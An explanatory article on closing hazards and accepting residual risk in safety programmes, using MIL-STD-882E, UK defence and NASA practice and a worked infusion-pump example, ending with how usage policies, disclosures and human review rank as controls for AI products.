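# Closing hazards and accepting residual risk in safety programmes

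## What do closing a hazard and accepting its residual risk mean?

System safety is the branch of engineering that deals with hazards, the ways a system could hurt people, damage property or harm the environment. Its practitioners look for hazards before an accident happens, list them, and try to reduce the danger from each. Closing a hazard means deciding that this work on it is complete. Few hazards disappear altogether, so somebody also has to decide whether to go ahead with the danger that remains, called the residual risk. The decision to go ahead is called risk acceptance.

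Much of the vocabulary comes from the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which dates from 1969. The current edition, 882E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), amended in September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1* (2023), lists the amended version as active. The standard may soon change. In *MIL-STD-882E*, two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in it and that a joint working group had yet to recommend whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian standard. The U.S. Air Force still referred to the standard's risk matrix in local safety rules of May 2026.

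### An infusion pump that can run too fast

Suppose a company is developing an infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets, for use with strong painkillers. In a bench test, an engineer unplugs the sensor that counts the motor's turns, and the motor speeds up because it no longer receives a count. The pump can therefore deliver the drug too fast, which is a *hazard*, a condition of a system that could lead to harm. The *accident* (US defence texts say "mishap") is the harmful event that the hazard can lead to, here a patient who receives an overdose, stops breathing and dies. The unplugged sensor is a cause of the hazard. It is useful to distinguish the three because one hazard can have several causes, such as a sensor fault or a software error, and can lead to more than one accident.

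The engineer opens an entry in the project's *hazard log*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for its project teams, describes the log as a live record that stays with the system for its whole life. Despite its name, the log also covers accidents, controls and the reasons for past decisions. When the US Department of Defense writes hazard tracking into a contract, the contractor's log must include the hazard and its causes, the accident, the controls, the method of verifying them, the hazard's status and the person who has to act. For each acceptance of risk, it must also record the accepting official's title and organisation, the date, and where to find the signed document.

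Next the engineers rate the *risk*, which combines how bad the accident would be (*severity*) with how likely it is (*probability*). The Department of Defense uses four severity categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
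- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one day of work, reversible moderate damage to the environment, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: an injury or illness that costs no working day, minimal damage to the environment, or a loss under $100,000.

Probability has five levels, plus a sixth for hazards that no longer exist. The levels are defined in words, and the figures in the table below are the department's optional examples.

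| Probability | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
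| Improbable (E): less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F): cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

An overdose can kill, so the hazard belongs in the Catastrophic column. Suppose the engineers estimate that one pump in 200 would kill a patient by overdose during its working life if nothing were done. That probability counts as Occasional, so the entry gets the code 1C, which is rated High.

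They then add *controls*, measures that remove a hazard or lower its risk. A separate flow monitor will clamp the tube shut when the drug runs too fast, and they expect it to miss one runaway in a thousand. The estimate drops to one pump in 200,000, which is Remote, and the rating to Serious. They also redesign the drive so that in nine cases out of ten a lost sensor signal stops the motor. Now the figure is one in two million, or Improbable, and the code is 1E: Medium. (Multiplying the figures like this assumes that the monitor and the drive fail independently. If both run off the same power supply, they may not.)

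The matrix is coarse. The flow monitor cut the risk a thousandfold and the new drive cut it tenfold, but each moved the entry only one row. The matrix gives the same rating to a pump that causes one death in 2,000 working lives and one that causes one death in 200,000.

The unit of exposure matters even more. If a pump runs for 50,000 hours in its life, one death per 200 pump lives is one per ten million hours. By the same example figures, that is Improbable, so the prototype would rate Medium before anyone had fixed anything. The department allows a programme to count per item life, per flight hour, per firing or in other units, but requires it to document its numerical definitions.

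The rating in the Catastrophic column never falls below Medium, however unlikely a death is. Low appears only in the Negligible column, so the pump could be rated Low only if its worst possible outcome were trivial. Otherwise, the company would have to eliminate the hazard to get below Medium.

The meaning of a risk level also depends on the matrix used. According to the U.S. Air Force supplement, staff at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, use a local matrix in which a risk that 882E would class as Serious counts as Medium. Readers therefore need to know which matrix a report uses to understand what it means by "Medium".

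After a risk is rated, someone still has to decide whether it is tolerable. British practice uses three bands. An unacceptable risk is too high to run in ordinary circumstances. People may run a tolerable risk if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. A broadly acceptable risk is low enough that it needs little beyond a check that it stays low.

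### Verification, closure and acceptance

The company has to make three decisions about this entry between design and hospital use, and they are easy to confuse.

One question is whether the controls work. Answering it is called *verification*, which in the Department of Defense process means confirming both that the control is there and that it is effective. For example, an inspector can see that every pump leaving the factory has a flow monitor, but only a test or a good analysis will show whether the monitor clamps the tube in time.

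*Closure* is the recorded decision that no further action on the hazard is outstanding. If the flow monitor has been verified but the new drive hasn't been built, the hazard can't be closed. The UK Ministry of Defence advises its teams to keep a hazard open, and treat any ALARP argument as provisional, until somebody has confirmed that every control is satisfactorily complete. Its example is a control that depends on an operating procedure, which might not be written until long after the designers have found the hazard.

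*Acceptance* is the decision to proceed with the risk that remains, made by someone with the authority to do so. The higher the risk rating, the more senior that person usually is. A technician who shows that the monitor catches 999 runaways in 1,000 has measured the remaining risk, but someone with authority must still decide whether patients should bear it. Accepting the risk also does not repair a monitor that jams. The Department of Defense requires acceptance before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, so acceptance must come before first use.

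Official documents separate closing a hazard from accepting its residual risk, though not all in the same way. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), a conference talk on the standard's eight-step process, lists verification as step six and acceptance as step seven, but has no step for closure. The U.S. Army's system safety pamphlet, *DA PAM 385–16* (2008), has separate paragraphs for risk decisions and for "hazard closeout".

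SAMSO (the Space and Missile Systems Organization), an older Air Force body, considered a safety concern closed only if the design had removed the hazard and somebody had confirmed it, or if controls were in place and tests or analysis had verified them. It separately defined an accepted risk as a residual hazard that programme management had accepted after thorough review, so under these definitions management's acceptance alone did not close a concern.

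The Space Shuttle programme used "accepted risk" differently from 882E. In a 1988 study from the National Academies Press, Shuttle hazards fall into three classes: eliminated, controlled, and "accepted risk", which covers any hazard that engineers could not feasibly eliminate or control. Under 882E, somebody must still accept a Medium risk for the pump even if all its controls work as intended. Anyone using the phrase across programmes therefore needs to know which sense applies.

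### Open, closed and eliminated

The pump's log has an example of how the decisions combine. In March the company wants nurses to try the prototype on healthy volunteers. The flow monitor doesn't exist yet and the motor still has its old drive, so the over-delivery hazard is open at 1C. For the trial, the company loads the pump with a small bag of saline in place of the painkiller. If the motor runs out of control, a volunteer gets some salt water too quickly and perhaps a sore arm, so the severity is Negligible. The engineers leave the probability at Occasional, which makes the rating for the trial 4C, or Low.

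The Department of Defense calls this *event risk*, the risk from a hazard for a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test. A manager accepts it only for this prototype, this fluid and these two days, so the acceptance lapses if somebody loads a painkiller. The entry now carries three codes: 1C for the initial risk, 4C for the event risk, and 1E for the target risk, the level that the programme manager plans to reach. The entry stays open because the work needed to reach 1E has barely begun.

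The UK Ministry of Defence holds that nobody should use equipment where it may present a hazard, even in trials, until its risks have been formally declared ALARP. Under strict guidelines, it allows military exceptions in which that declaration is made with some controls still outstanding.

By November the production pump has the flow monitor and the new drive, and tests support the estimates. The project's safety committee finds nothing left to do and closes the hazard's log entry. An executive with the authority to accept a Medium risk signs to accept it for use in hospitals. The log now shows the hazard as closed, with its risk accepted at 1E. The hazard still exists, and if the estimate is right, about one pump in two million will kill somebody.

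Another entry in the same log closes with no residual risk to accept. The early design ran on mains power, and a cracked case could have put live metal against a patient. The company removes the mains supply and runs the pump on low-voltage batteries, which staff charge in another room. Once an inspector has confirmed that the production pump has no mains connection, and so cannot give a mains shock, the entry moves to level F and closes. Telling nurses not to use cracked pumps would not have been enough because, as Gill notes, no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can move a hazard to "eliminated". However, batteries can go flat, and a pump that stops during an infusion is a new hazard with its own entry.

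### What closing an entry does to it

An open entry requires work, which usually takes somebody's time and part of a budget. In British defence projects, the safety committee regularly reviews the outstanding issues in the log to make sure people complete the actions. Once an entry is closed, the committee has nothing left to follow up on it, and a manager has little reason to keep paying for work that the log shows as done.

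MIL-STD-882E dropped the term "residual risk" partly because of this effect, since the term went with the habit of "closing" hazards. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a talk on the new definitions, explained that programmes which closed hazards failed to keep looking for further reductions over the life of the system. Her slides contain no cases or figures, so this is the judgement of people close to the standard and not a measured result. The claim is still plausible. Suppose a supplier offers a better sensor for a few dollars more, two years after the pump's launch. An engineer has a reason to price the change if the over-delivery entry is open, but probably nobody will if it is closed, although patients are running the same risk as before.

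Leaving every hazard open draws attention away from the serious ones. After the loss of the Shuttle *Columbia*, NASA reviewed its waivers, the formal permissions to fly with accepted flaws. Reviewers found thousands that covered parts no longer flying, systems since redesigned, or procedures the orbiter no longer needed. In *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, the programme's deputy manager, Wayne Hale, argued that clearing them out would keep managers' attention on the real problems. A pump maker with 400 open entries, most of them trivial, has the same difficulty. Closing the trivial ones frees time and money for work on the runaway motor, which can kill a patient, but that work loses both if the motor's entry is closed too soon.

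## What evidence is needed to close a hazard?

Before the pump company closes the over-delivery entry, it has to show that it has looked for every credible way the pump could run too fast and that a working control deals with each one. Forms and job titles vary between industries, but the steps usually follow the same order, starting with the causes and ending with a signature.

### From causes to a signature

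The engineers start with causes because a control often acts on only one of them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for its contracts, requires a contractor to identify hazards from all credible causes, including random breakdowns, design mistakes, human error and unauthorised electronic access. The contractor must also consider harm from a system that is working normally. If a nurse enters 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5, the pump delivers 50. The flow monitor does not detect the mistake because it compares the delivered rate with the set rate. The company tracks that mistake in a separate entry, with a dose limit for each drug as the control.

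A missed cause can also make the risk estimate too low. The estimate of one death in two million pump lives assumes that every runaway begins with a lost sensor signal, the only cause the new drive helps with. If one runaway in five instead comes from a software error, the estimate rises to about one in 700,000. That makes the hazard Remote and the rating Serious, so a more senior person may have to accept the risk.

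Each cause then needs a control. The ministry's contractors must prefer to eliminate the hazard, then to substitute something less dangerous, then to add engineered protection, and only then to rely on procedures or other administrative controls. People disagree about whether an instruction can ever justify closing a hazard.

Each control also needs an owner. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its project teams that a hazard usually has no single owner, because its controls belong to different people. The main contractor might own a design change, while a training authority owns a new lesson for maintainers and the user owns an operating procedure. If nobody is named as the lesson's owner, the designers can finish their own work and assume that somebody else is writing it.

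The owners must then verify that their controls exist and work. AcqNotes' *Element 6 Verify, Validate, and Document Risk Reduction*, a web summary of the US defence procedure, lists analysis, testing, demonstration and inspection as ways to do this.

The engineers estimate the risk again only after that, using the controls as built. The November figure has to come from results rather than from the target planned in March. If tests had shown the monitor missing five runaways in a thousand instead of one, the estimate would be one in 400,000 and the rating would be Serious. The ministry also requires contractors to record the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind the estimate so that somebody else can reconstruct it.

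Whoever checks the evidence for closing a hazard should be independent of the work. A British defence contractor's safety auditor must be independent of the areas under audit, and the Ministry of Defence can also appoint its own auditor. Checks described as independent are not always so. In the 1988 Shuttle study from the National Academies Press, reviewers found that IBM, which produced the Shuttle's software, also did the "independent" verification of that software, with some checks by NASA.

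A NASA (2018) glossary of safety terms defines "concurrence" as a formal record of agreement or opinion that carries no authority to approve or accept risk, so an acceptance authority must still sign after reviewers agree. That signature is only as reliable as the work it is based on. For example, reviewers had signed off the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod before one of the aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006.

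For the pump, a complete closing entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Over-delivery hazard, November |
|---|---|
| System | Production pump, with hardware revision and software version |
| Hazard and accident | Pump delivers painkiller faster than the set rate; patient stops breathing and dies |
| Causes | Lost sensor signal; error in the motor-control software |
| Controls and owners | New drive (electronics manager); flow monitor (supplier's chief engineer); strict development process for the software (software manager) |
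| Proof that they exist | Inspection of the drive and monitor on every pump; check of the software version; audit of the development records |
| Proof that they work | Drive stopped the motor in 930 of 1,000 disconnections; monitor clamped the tube in all 3,000 forced runaways |
| Risk | 1C before controls, 1E after, with the calculation and its assumptions |
| Conditions of use | Hospital tests the monitor once a year |
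| Outstanding actions | None |
| Reason for stopping here | Comparison of further controls, their cost and the safety they would add |
| Review | Reviewer's name and employer, date, any objections and the replies |
| Decisions | Committee's closure, with date; executive's acceptance, with title, date and signed document |

The entry gives no failure rate for the software. The company has evidence about how its programmers worked, which is a different kind of evidence from the results of 3,000 forced runaways.

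### How British defence and NASA record unfinished work

British defence teams keep a hazard open until somebody has confirmed every control. To show progress, the UK Ministry of Defence's guide *Hazard Log* suggests a status field that marks each entry as new, awaiting confirmation of its controls, or ALARP. Readers can then tell whether the design that addresses a hazard is finished or only promised.

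This is slightly less clear when a team uses the exception for military need to declare ALARP early. Declaring ALARP doesn't put the missing controls in place, so the entry should presumably stay open while someone continues to follow up on them.

The ministry's teams don't delete entries. If a hazard no longer applies, they close it, mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and write down why. For example, a designer may propose in three years that the pump have a charging dock that plugs into the wall while the pump is running. She could then read in the closed mains-shock entry why the company gave up mains power, instead of having to find out again. Only the log's administrator can add, edit or close entries, and everyone else can only read them. The ministry also warns its teams that the log could come up in legal proceedings.

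NASA's Shuttle categories described what engineers had done about a hazard. A hazard was "eliminated" if they had removed its source, and "controlled" if a design change, a safety or warning device, a new procedure or a limit on operations had dealt with it effectively. Any other hazard was an "accepted risk". The pump's mains shock would count as eliminated and its runaway motor as controlled. The "controlled" category doesn't show how often the control fails, so a reader who wants to know the risk also needs the estimate.

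NASA uses hazard reports for equipment going to the International Space Station, and a safety panel reviews them as the design matures. The early reports mainly cover causes and controls. By the final review, a report must also give the verification methods and the status of each. The project manager signs the report first, then the panel's chair.

The chair may sign while some verifications are still open if no other work remains. The open items go on a tracking log, and NASA withholds approval to fly until the applicable ones are complete. Checks that astronauts can make only when they switch on the equipment in orbit are an exception. If one of these checks fails, the crew may be restricted in how they can use the equipment.

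This arrangement is practical because a launch programme can finish its analysis months before the last inspection. However, some work may still be unfinished when a hazard report is fully signed, so anyone relying on the report also needs to check the tracking log.

### Conditions that pass to the operator

The manufacturer can design the yearly monitor test in the pump's entry and explain it in the manual, but a hospital technician has to do it. If the technician doesn't, the entry relies on a control that has lapsed.

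A railway supplier lists safety-related application conditions in its safety case. These are conditions that others must meet for the product to be safe, such as a temperature limit, a maintenance interval or a rule for staff. They are part of practice under two European standards, EN 50126, which covers the management of reliability and safety over a railway system's life, and EN 50129, which covers electronic signalling. The supplier can then finish its own work, but the railway, or the firm that builds the product into a larger system, still has to meet each condition or find another way to control the hazard.

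British defence contractors must similarly give the ministry a safety summary that states the assumptions behind their analysis and the limits on safe use, in enough detail for the operator and the system integrator to do their own safety work. If a project team finds a hazard that belongs to another project, it must report it to the person with authority there and record in its own log that it did so.

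A condition of use should therefore appear in the receiver's log as a control with an owner and a check. If it appears only deep in a manual, the supplier's log can show the hazard as closed while nobody at the hospital knows they have to meet the condition.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Inspection is the best and usually the cheapest evidence that a control exists, but it is poor evidence that the control works. Data from real use are, in principle, the best evidence that a control works, followed by tests, then analysis, and then inspection.

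Field data rank first because they come from real nurses and patients and include conditions that no test engineer thought of. However, people have to run the risk before the data exist, and the data are only as reliable as the reporting. A record from an earlier model or a different kind of ward may also provide little information about the pump in question. For a new product, then, tests are normally the strongest evidence available before first use, and the ministry ordinarily prefers them.

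Sometimes engineers have to rely on analysis because they can't wait for every component to wear out. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they go through the parts of a design and work out how each could fail and what would follow. Combined with the manufacturers' failure rates, this can show that a design meets a numerical target. But it doesn't account for failures the analysts leave out. The pump calculation that ignored software errors was wrong by a factor of nearly three.

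The ministry also requires contractors to use engineering methods that can turn up counter-evidence, or signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements. The 1988 Shuttle reviewers thought that NASA's written reasons for keeping critical parts leaned towards proving the design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence to the contrary. Successful tests are more convincing if the testers were trying to make the monitor fail.

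### How far clean tests can go

Suppose the flow monitor misses a fraction p of runaways. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give such a run only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the testers can claim only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The pump company's 3,000 forced runaways support the claim that the miss rate is at most about 1 in 1,000, as its estimate requires.

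Nobody will confirm the final figure directly. By the same rule, to support one death in two million pump lives, the company would have to watch six million pumps from first use to scrap without an overdose death. Ten thousand complete lives without a death would support only 3 in 10,000, which is Remote. The company instead tests the monitor and the drive separately and multiplies the results. This saves millions of trials, but the answer depends on the two failing independently.

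Testers widely use this method for mechanical and electrical products. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula above gives 22, so the smaller number must depend on more than the number of passes, such as earlier knowledge of the product or a test harsher than normal use.

The trials must also resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes operational testing, in which testers treat the software as a black box and feed it randomly generated inputs. The results apply to patients only if those inputs reflect hospital conditions. For example, three thousand runaway trials using water at room temperature may reveal little about how the pump behaves with a thick drug in a cold ambulance.

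Independence is harder to check. If one well-adjusted monitor on one bench passes 3,000 times, many of those passes may have the same explanation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) includes a proof about an assessor who leaves some room for tests that tend to succeed together, and who reasons as pessimistically as that doubt allows. As the run of passes grows without end, she becomes certain that the software has missed its target. This happens because even a good program would eventually fail if tests were independent, whereas a program whose successes all come together might never fail on the bench. This is a worst case and no reason to stop testing, but it does mean that ten thousand near-copies of one test can be much weaker evidence than ten thousand independent tests.

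*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a failure, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the tally and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count at zero. Many engineers would restart the count after fixing the fault and regard that as cautious.

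For the monitor, whether the simple count or a fresh start is stricter depends on when the failure occurred. With one failure on record, the simple count requires about 4,740 trials in total to support 1 in 1,000. If the failure came on trial 100, the company has 4,640 trials left to run, more than the 3,000 needed for a fresh start. If it came on trial 2,500, only 2,240 remain, so the fresh start is stricter. The cautious choice is the rule that requires more further trials.

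### Software and the rigour of its development

Software doesn't wear out like a motor bearing, whose maker can supply a failure rate. A software fault is a mistake that somebody made. It is in every copy and causes a failure whenever certain inputs arrive. The failure rate depends on how often those inputs arrive, which the programmers seldom know. If the inputs are rare enough, 10,000 random tests will probably miss them.

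Safety standards therefore call for more careful development where the danger is greater. The UK Ministry of Defence uses design integrity, the rigour of the development process, "in place of an absolute probability of failure". Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers set the level of rigour by combining the severity of the accident with how much control the software has over the hazard. At the most demanding level, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, then carry out in-depth safety testing. As the levels become less demanding, they may skip the code analysis, and then the design analysis as well. If they leave tasks at the top level unfinished, the programme must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, these software criteria help to define the risk when an official decides whether to accept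 it.

The objection is that rigour doesn't measure risk. Two teams can complete the same tasks, one well and one badly, and get the same rating even if their software fails at very different rates. The official who accepts the risk learns how hard people looked for faults but not how many they missed. Faults are even harder to look for in machine learning systems, because engineers may be unable to trace a safety requirement through to the software.

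The objection is right about measurement, but rigour can still be useful. A reviewer reading the code may find a fault in an afternoon that random testing would take a million runs to trigger. Testing is also not a practical alternative for very low failure rates. But an assessor shouldn't turn a completed checklist into a probability without admitting that the number is a belief.

In conservative Bayesian methods, the assessor explicitly states how confident she was before testing, makes the most pessimistic assumption about anything she has not specified, and works out the least confidence she should have after the tests.

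Suppose that the monitor runs on software, and that its strict development makes her 90% confident that it misses no more than one runaway in 10,000. For the other 10%, she assumes that it misses slightly more than one in 1,000, which is just enough to break the company's claim. She then needs about 830 clean trials to be 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than one in 1,000, far fewer than the 3,000 the simple rule requires. But if the development process makes her only 50% confident at the start, she needs about 3,270.

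## Can a warning or an instruction close a hazard?

The pump company controls mistyped rates with a dose limit in the software. A cheaper control would be an instruction in the manual for nurses to have a colleague check the rate before they start the pump. Whether that instruction could close the entry depends on how much risk it removes.

### The order of preference for controls

Standards bodies rank controls by type. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is a guide for people who draft safety standards. It has three ranks:

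1. Inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or lowers the risk by changing the product itself.
2. Guards and protective devices.
3. Information for end users.

Safety features built into a design tend to keep working, but guards can fail, people get round them, and users may not follow safety information. The guide therefore doesn't let a manufacturer substitute information for safe design or guards.

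MIL-STD-882E has a longer order, shown here with possible controls for the mistyped rate:

| Rank | Type of control | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design or material that eliminates the hazard | No keypad; the pump reads the rate from the prescription |
| 2 | Alter the design to lower severity or probability | Smaller drug bag, so a wrong rate delivers less |
| 3 | Add an engineered feature or device | Software that refuses a rate above the drug's limit |
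| 4 | Add a warning device | Alarm that sounds at an unusually high rate |
| 5 | Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Second nurse checks the rate |

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), an earlier edition of the standard, had four ranks, with "design for minimum risk" at the top and procedures and training at the bottom.

An alarm ranks above a label because it sounds when the danger is present, while a label never changes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP08. Risk Reduction* (2021) ranks warning notices last, below procedures, and treats signs and written warnings as unsuitable as the only control where an accident would be severe. Under 882E, programmes should avoid relying only on the fifth rank for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. A mistyped painkiller rate can kill, so the line in the manual shouldn't close the entry by itself.

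### Why 90% compliance is worth at most a factor of ten

The software limit works even if the nurse has never heard of it, but for the instruction to work, she must notice it, understand it, remember it at the right moment and follow it, for every infusion. If nine nurses in ten succeed at each of those four steps, about 66% complete all four.

Suppose nurses follow an instruction on a fraction c of occasions, and following it prevents a fraction e of the accidents that would otherwise happen. Then:

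remaining risk = original risk × (1 − c × e)

With 90% compliance and a check that never misses an error, a tenth of the original risk remains, so the company can claim at most a tenfold reduction. If the second nurse misses one error in ten, the reduction falls to about fivefold.

Suppose mistyped rates would kill a patient in one of every 2,000 pump lifetimes. That probability is Remote, and the risk is rated Serious. A tenfold reduction gives one in 20,000, which is still Remote and still Serious. To reach Improbable, the company needs a more than 500-fold reduction, so nurses would have to check the rate perfectly more than 99.8% of the time.

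The formula also assumes that infusions where the check is skipped are no riskier than the others. This is probably too optimistic, because nurses are more likely both to skip the check and to mistype when the ward is short of staff. If they skip it for 10% of infusions, and those carry 30% of the risk, the check reduces the risk by a factor of about three. A second instruction may not help much either, because a nurse who is too busy to do the first check will often skip the second as well.

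### What people do with warnings and alerts

Experiments on warning labels suggest that 90% compliance can be an optimistic assumption. In *The Effect of Adding Symbols to Written Warning Labels on User Behavior and Recall*, a 1988 experiment, Friedmann had people use household products that carried warning labels. 88% of participants noticed the warning, 46% read it and 27% followed it. By the formula above, 27% compliance can't cut the risk by more than a factor of about 1.4. These were ordinary consumers using a product once, so the figure doesn't transfer to trained nurses, but most of the people who didn't follow the warning had noticed it.

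Drug-safety alerts are a closer comparison. Many hospitals use prescribing software that interrupts a doctor when an order conflicts with, say, an allergy or another drug. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers on these alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert, because many alerts are wrong or irrelevant for the patient. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode about 53% of them. The researchers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, including 92% of those for allergy alerts but only 12% of those for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. On these figures, clinicians wrongly overrode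 roughly a quarter of all the alerts.

The allergy result also shows how a warning system can make its users less attentive. A doctor who is right to dismiss nearly every allergy alert learns to dismiss them quickly, including the one she should act on. Guide 51 advises against unnecessary information because it lowers the value of the information that users need. An extra warning can therefore weaken the existing ones, and a manufacturer should take that into account before adding it.

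### Instructions and disclosures

Safety information can tell readers how to avoid a danger or only report that it exists. Johner Institute's *Risk mitigation through information*, an article by a medical-device consultancy, illustrates the difference with electric shock. A manual may list shock as a risk that remains even though the device meets the electrical standards. This may help a hospital decide whether to buy the device, but it doesn't help anyone avoid a shock if the device is faulty. An instruction to unplug the device before opening the case does make a technician safer, provided the technician follows it.

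European rules once seemed not to count warnings or instructions as reducing risk. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical-device risks, lists "information for safety" as a control, after safe design and protective measures. CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), the European edition of the standard, added annexes comparing the standard with the EU directives then in force. Under these annexes, manufacturers could not attribute any additional risk reduction to information given to users. The argument was that the main directive required manufacturers to inform users of residual risks, which indicated that the information did not reduce those risks any further.

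This argument works for disclosures but not for instructions. If an instruction to unplug the device prevents shocks, it lowers the remaining risk. The same annexes also required manufacturers to keep applying the lower-ranked controls after design had made a risk acceptable, unless those controls would not improve safety. The annexes could therefore require manufacturers to write an instruction while forbidding them to count its effect on the risk.

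Notified bodies, the private organisations that assess medical devices for the European market, worked out a compromise with industry. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) allows a manufacturer to claim risk reduction for an instruction that tells the user what to do or avoid to prevent a hazardous situation, but not for disclosing a residual risk. The paper was guidance, and the European Commission had not accepted it. Team-NB (2015), the notified bodies' association, also held that publishing residual risks does not reduce them.

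The current law fits that reading. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) ranks information for safety, with training where appropriate, third among its measures for reducing risk. A separate sentence requires manufacturers to inform users of any residual risks.

For the pump, the instruction "confirm the rate with a second nurse" can go in the hazard log as a control, with evidence of how often it works. The warning "Incorrect rates may cause overdose" also belongs in the manual, but it should not change the risk estimate.

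### When a procedure deserves credit

Under a strict reading of the hierarchy, some hazards of useful products could never be closed. A strong painkiller can stop a patient's breathing even at the prescribed rate. No pump design removes that risk, so somebody has to watch the patient. A twin-engine airliner can lose an engine just after take-off. Designers give it enough power to climb on the other engine, but the pilots still have to fly it correctly.

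Pilots can follow a written procedure reliably because airlines have them rehearse it in simulators and examiners test them at regular intervals. But designers can still expect too much of a trained crew, as Boeing did when it assumed how pilots would respond to a fault on the 737 MAX.

Surgical checklists have had mixed results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, published by Haynes and colleagues in 2009, compared results at eight hospitals before and after they introduced a checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, published by Urbach and colleagues in 2014, studied 101 hospitals that had adopted checklists. Deaths there went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could have been due to chance.

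Neither study had a randomised control group, so some of the improvement in the first may have had other causes. Staff can also tick a box without doing the check. Copying the benefit measured in one hospital into another's log is therefore unsafe.

A manufacturer should be able to show four things before it counts a procedure as a control:

- **Written:** The procedure names who acts, when, and what they do. "Take care when setting the rate" fails this test.
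- **Trained:** The people who must follow it have practised it, and new staff will too. Guide 51's drafters note that employers can often control risk through training and required equipment, which may not be possible in a home. A pump for home use therefore deserves less credit for the same instruction.
- **Tested with real users:** Notified bodies' auditors ask whether the manufacturer has shown that its information for safety is effective. According to the Johner Institute, manufacturers usually do this with usability tests.
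- **Monitored:** Somebody checks that people still follow it after the first month. The UK Ministry of Defence requires monitoring of risk-reduction measures after their introduction.

The ministry also wants failure rates for human tasks to be based on experience of the same or similar tasks under similar conditions, where such experience exists. Suppose the company watches nurses set up 300 infusions, and they do the second check correctly every time. By the rule for clean tests, this supports a failure rate below about 1%, or a hundredfold reduction. The mistyped-rate hazard would then be one in 200,000, which is still Serious. The failure rate in normal use is probably higher, since people tend to follow procedures more carefully when watched.

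The company could also make the pump start only after a second nurse scans her badge. This moves part of the procedure into the third rank, and the pump can record every scan. Nurses might still lend each other badges. The manufacturer can't dismiss this as misuse, because Guide 51 requires drafters to consider readily predictable behaviour that the supplier didn't intend. The European Union also requires device makers to reduce use errors through ergonomic design and to consider what users know and where they work.

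### Usage policies, notices and human review of AI

Many controls on AI products belong to the last rank. A usage policy that forbids fraud, for example, may stop a well-meaning customer who didn't realise that a use was forbidden, but fraudsters will almost never comply with it. If the provider also detects fraud and suspends accounts, it should measure those controls separately.

An organisation also can't match a policy to hazards that nobody has listed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

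"AI can make mistakes" is a disclosure, so it should not count as reducing risk in a hazard log. "Check the output" is an instruction, but a poor one, because it doesn't specify what to check or what to check it against. "Compare the dose with the hospital's drug guide before giving it" is specific enough to test.

Human review is the most substantial of these controls, and the same formula applies. If reviewers look at 80% of outputs and catch 70% of the errors in them, they catch 56% of all errors and cut the risk by a factor of about 2.3. Developers need the catch rate more than any other number in this calculation, but they often don't have it.

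Recent experiments give reason to doubt that instructions are highly effective. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had taken a course on using AI that covered how to judge its answers critically. The doctors then diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the group with unaltered suggestions.

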